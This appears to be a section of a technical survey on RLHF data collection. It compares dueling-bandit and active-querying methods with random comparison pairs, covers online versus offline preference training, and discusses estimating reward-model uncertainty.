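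## What did practice lose by leaving out guarantees and active querying?

One view is that developers lost very little, because labels were affordable, annotators produced them in large batches, and the theorems rested on assumptions that nobody could check. The opposing view is that developers bought far more labels than they needed and had no warning of when a reward model's scores were unreliable.

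Both views can be partly right, because developers choose separately whether to use a formal bound, the algorithms that theorists designed to achieve it, and a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. For example, a team can run a bandit algorithm without a proven bound, or measure uncertainty while still showing people random pairs.

Practice lost little by leaving out the bound itself. It could have helped practitioners decide how many labels to buy, but its constants are too large for that. Even with only five features, Pacchiano and colleagues' bound was still too loose to be useful after 100 million comparisons, about 1,500 times the size of the 2020 summarization dataset. A learning curve at least shows whether the latest batch of labels helped.

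Collecting labels sometimes took a lot of human time, though. An Atari run in 2017 needed only about five hours of human work, but text takes longer to judge. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, assume five minutes per comparison of summaries, so 100,000 comparisons would take about four years of full-time work. An algorithm that needed a tenth as many comparisons would save about 7,500 hours.

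### Was regret the right target?

Dueling bandit algorithms were mostly designed to keep regret low, where regret is the total loss from choosing worse options while learning. This matters when people have to use every option the algorithm tries. It matters less to a developer who hires annotators, because annotators are paid the same for reading two bad replies as for reading two good ones, and the public uses only the final model.

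Interleaved Filter shows how much the two goals can differ. In the earlier example with three arms and 10,000 rounds, it found the best arm after about 1,270 duels, then played that arm against itself for the remaining 8,730 rounds. A developer would not pay for those comparisons, but would stop or ask about something else.

Low regret still has some value to her. If the average regret per round is small, a policy picked at random from the run will be good on average, so a regret bound indirectly bounds the quality of the final model. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta et al., 2023) targets the final policy directly. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), it was among the first papers to formalise active learning for RLHF, and its guarantee limits the worst-case shortfall of the policy the learner ends up with.

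Regret becomes the right measure again when the people giving feedback are also the users. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) bounds cumulative regret for a learner that starts from a fixed set of comparisons and then receives numerical scores. One of its cases is a general model that has to adapt quickly to a single user, who reads every bad reply while it learns.

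### Experiments with chosen pairs

Gleave and Irving tested active querying on real human judgments. They took about 93,000 summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues and hid the answers. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the answer to the one it rated most informative, up to 4,096 answers in total. The reward model had 417 million parameters.

None of the three query-selection rules tested produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice did. The first selected the pair whose predicted outcome was closest to even, the second selected the pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and the third followed the predictions of a randomly chosen ensemble member.

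Near-even predictions are a poor guide to which pairs to query because they have two possible causes. The model may not have learned enough to tell which summary is better, or the summaries may be equally good, in which case 50% is the correct prediction and another answer would be random. Gleave and Irving also note that their setup may understate the benefit of active querying, since the algorithm could choose only from existing pairs.

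*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) gave the algorithm much more to choose from. In each round, Google's small Gemini Nano model generated 100 candidate replies to each of 32 prompts, and the algorithm picked two replies per prompt for comparison. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks on top of a frozen Gemini Nano. A larger reward model, fitted to Anthropic's human comparisons, simulated the annotator's choices.

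Their best rule was double Thompson sampling, which comes from the dueling bandit literature. It picks a member of the ensemble at random and takes the reply that member scores highest, then repeats the draw until it gets a different reply to compare with the first. If six of the ten members score reply A highest, three score B highest and one scores C highest, the rule compares A with B about 71% of the time and A with C about 22%. It almost never compares a reply that no member scores highest.

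Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance of random pairs after 30,000. A rule called infomax, which picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble, did well at first but later fell far behind. Infomax is similar to the rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, and both have the weakness of selecting replies already known to be poor. Dwaracherla and colleagues judged each reward model by having it select the best of 100 replies, without retraining the language model.

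Active querying also works without a separate reward model, at least on small models. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applied it to DPO, with GPT-4 supplying the labels. The method selects the pairs about which the model is most certain, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets confidently wrong, and this rule finds many of them. In tests with two models of about 800 million parameters, it raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points on average. For summaries of Reddit posts, 256 selected pairs gave the same win rate, 56%, as 512 random ones. With 128 pairs there was no clear difference, since the model had not yet learned anything about GPT-4's preferences.

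That advantage largely disappeared on newer models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The rule first selects the prompts on which the model's replies vary most, then the pairs with the widest predicted gap. The labels came from three reward models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs in win rate, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long.

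The exception was Gemma-2B, a model prone to collapse in training. With random pairs and one of the judges, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points, with very large differences between runs. With selected pairs, the score hardly changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models start out so capable that they already learn enough from random pairs of their own replies. They tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

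*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the bandit algorithms themselves. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote replies, a selection rule picked two, and a large language model judged them. The researchers used these comparisons to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

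| Selection rule | What it compares | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two replies | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reply that looks safe against every rival, and its most dangerous rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A likely winner and a likely loser | 12.7 | 31.2 |
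| DeltaUCB | The pair that could have the widest gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's reply and a small model's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB have regret guarantees, but both did worse than random choice. They found good replies, as designed, so they often compared two strong ones, and DPO learned little from the small difference between them. The two rules that Melikidze and colleagues designed instead favor pairs with a wide gap in quality. DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

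Double Thompson sampling was therefore the best rule in one experiment and worse than random in another, probably because the comparisons were used differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 100 replies, so it had to distinguish between the leading candidates. DPO needs a clear contrast between good and bad replies. This need for contrast depends on the training method, because random pairs and double Thompson sampling both did much better when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, provided the dataset was large.

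The new rules need fewer labels but no less computing, because 30 models have to answer every prompt. Much of their advantage comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where double reversed Thompson sampling beat random choice by 18 points, compared with only 3 points in grade-school mathematics.

Dwaracherla et al., Muldrew et al. and Melikidze et al. all used AI systems in place of human annotators. Gleave and Irving used human judgments and found no benefit from active querying, though the ensemble and the pool of pairs they used may explain that result just as well as the human labels do. But no test with human annotators has yet confirmed that active querying saves a large amount of human labour.

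### Fresh comparisons and fixed ones

A developer can also keep the data informative by collecting comparisons of the current model's replies, without trying to pick the best pairs. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that this helped with summaries, though their results were noisy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that online methods, which learn from fresh replies, clearly outperformed offline methods, which use a fixed dataset. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data could explain the gap on its own. Offline training made models better at telling which of two replies was preferred but worse at writing good ones. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) adds that the gap persisted across different losses and as the models grew.

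In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested four procedures, each with the same number of comparisons. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one simulated judgment per prompt.

- Offline: every reply comes from the starting model.
- Periodic: after every 25,600 comparisons, the researchers retrain the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far, and the new policy writes the next replies.
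- Online: both models are updated after every 64 comparisons. The policy writes 16 replies to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them at random.
- Information-directed: the same as online, except that an ensemble picks the two replies whose predicted outcome is most uncertain.

All three alternatives did much better than the offline procedure. The information-directed one needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline procedure's performance with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both using fresh replies and choosing which pairs to compare, so we can't tell from it how much active querying adds by itself.

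Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, in which a million comparisons would achieve what otherwise takes a billion. They got this figure by extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of comparisons they had tested, so it rests on a guess about the curve's shape. Only the tenfold saving was measured, and that was with a simulated judge.

The selection rule here is infomax, the same rule that fell behind in the 2024 experiment. A plausible reason it did better this time is that the candidates came from a policy that kept improving, so even the most uncertain pair usually contained replies worth learning about.

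Online training also had a practical drawback. In tests by Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, which the researchers prevented by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every reply. A developer who chose fixed data in 2020 may have been avoiding a real risk of collapse.

Fresh data isn't always better, either. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained several models in two rounds, using every combination of fresh and outside replies, and found that which kind helped more depended on the model and its stage of training. A model's own replies also can't teach it about behaviour it hardly ever produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) concludes that online preference training cannot solve this problem by itself, and *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) mixes fresh replies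 with older data to address it.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Some developers did return to their annotators repeatedly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's procedure, called "iterated online RLHF". Crowdworkers compared replies from the latest models, and the researchers added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those to train new policies. The motive, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, is that a reward model trained on a weak model's replies has few good replies in its training data, so its high scores are the least reliable.

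Meta did much the same for Llama 2. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both companies typically repeated the process about once a week. Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout.

Bai and colleagues found that the quality of their models' replies, as scored by their final reward model, rose with the online data. However, the comparison wasn't at equal budgets, because the online model had about 20% more data than the earlier one, as well as better training settings.

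These rounds resemble online learning because each new model affects which replies people see next. But they adapt more slowly than a bandit algorithm and explore differently. A bandit algorithm can change its next question after every answer, while in weekly rounds Monday's answers don't affect Tuesday's questions. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) makes this distinction and says the batches are large because updating a language model takes a lot of resources.

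A bandit algorithm is also designed to try uncertain options. In an ordinary collection round, the variety comes from the randomness in the model's replies. Bai and colleagues were concerned that RLHF reduces this randomness and so narrows the data. Wu and colleagues' theorems on greedy sampling suggest that such randomness can be enough, but only when the KL penalty is strong.

Asking in batches is practical because an algorithm that selects pairs must first generate and score many candidates, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a person working live can't be kept waiting while it does so. Agnihotri and colleagues describe sending batches of pairs to annotators as the usual practice. They write that active learning with human raters is expensive, so developers keep the active querying but use a reward model instead of a person to answer the queries.

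Developers use simpler selection rules in published training recipes. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the data for the open models Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 came from the same fixed procedure, in which several models answer each prompt and a judge's scores determine the pair, however uncertain those scores are. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, developers paired replies from a large and a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's reply was better. This method needs no labels, so it saves more of them than any bandit algorithm, but the DeltaQwen row in the table shows how poorly a reward model trained on such data can perform.

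Developers that don't fully disclose their training methods may do something more elaborate. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the data and training details behind Claude and Llama 2 are not fully public. Asghari and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and took their prompts from a set the company routinely uses in training, so a large developer is interested in active querying. But their experiment used simulated feedback and is not evidence that Google trained a released model this way.

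### Knowing when the reward model is guessing

Measuring a reward model's uncertainty can be useful even if the measure is never used to select pairs for comparison. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, their reward model overrated the resulting summaries, and its scores gave no indication that the text was unfamiliar. The KL penalty offers some protection, but it is the same for any equally large departure from the reference model, whether or not the reward model's training data supports its scores for the new replies. Gleave and Irving proposed using uncertainty estimates to make training cautious only where the reward model's scores are uncertain. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm relies on the same idea.

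Reliable uncertainty estimates are hard to get. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could calculate exactly how wrong a second, ensemble-based model was about each pair. They then checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed more where its error was larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was never above 0.36, on a scale where 1 means disagreement ranks the errors perfectly and 0 means it is useless. They suspect that the members were too alike because they had all started from the same pretrained language model. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 reward models did not start from a shared pretrained model.

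Later ensembles look better. Dwaracherla and colleagues give an example in which the simulated judge preferred one reply to another 57.5% of the time. Their ensemble at first predicted the opposite preference, but its margin of error included the correct one, so the algorithm did not rule it out and eventually reached the correct prediction. A single reward model without a margin of error ended up with the wrong prediction.

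Such ensembles also no longer require training several full reward models. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to one shared language model, which increased the number of parameters by well under 5%.

Neither group reports whether its ensemble can recognise replies from a policy that has trained too long against the reward model, which is when developers would most need a warning. Teams that settled for a single reward model around 2020 probably gave up an unreliable warning signal, but they also stopped collecting evidence that might have shown how to improve it.
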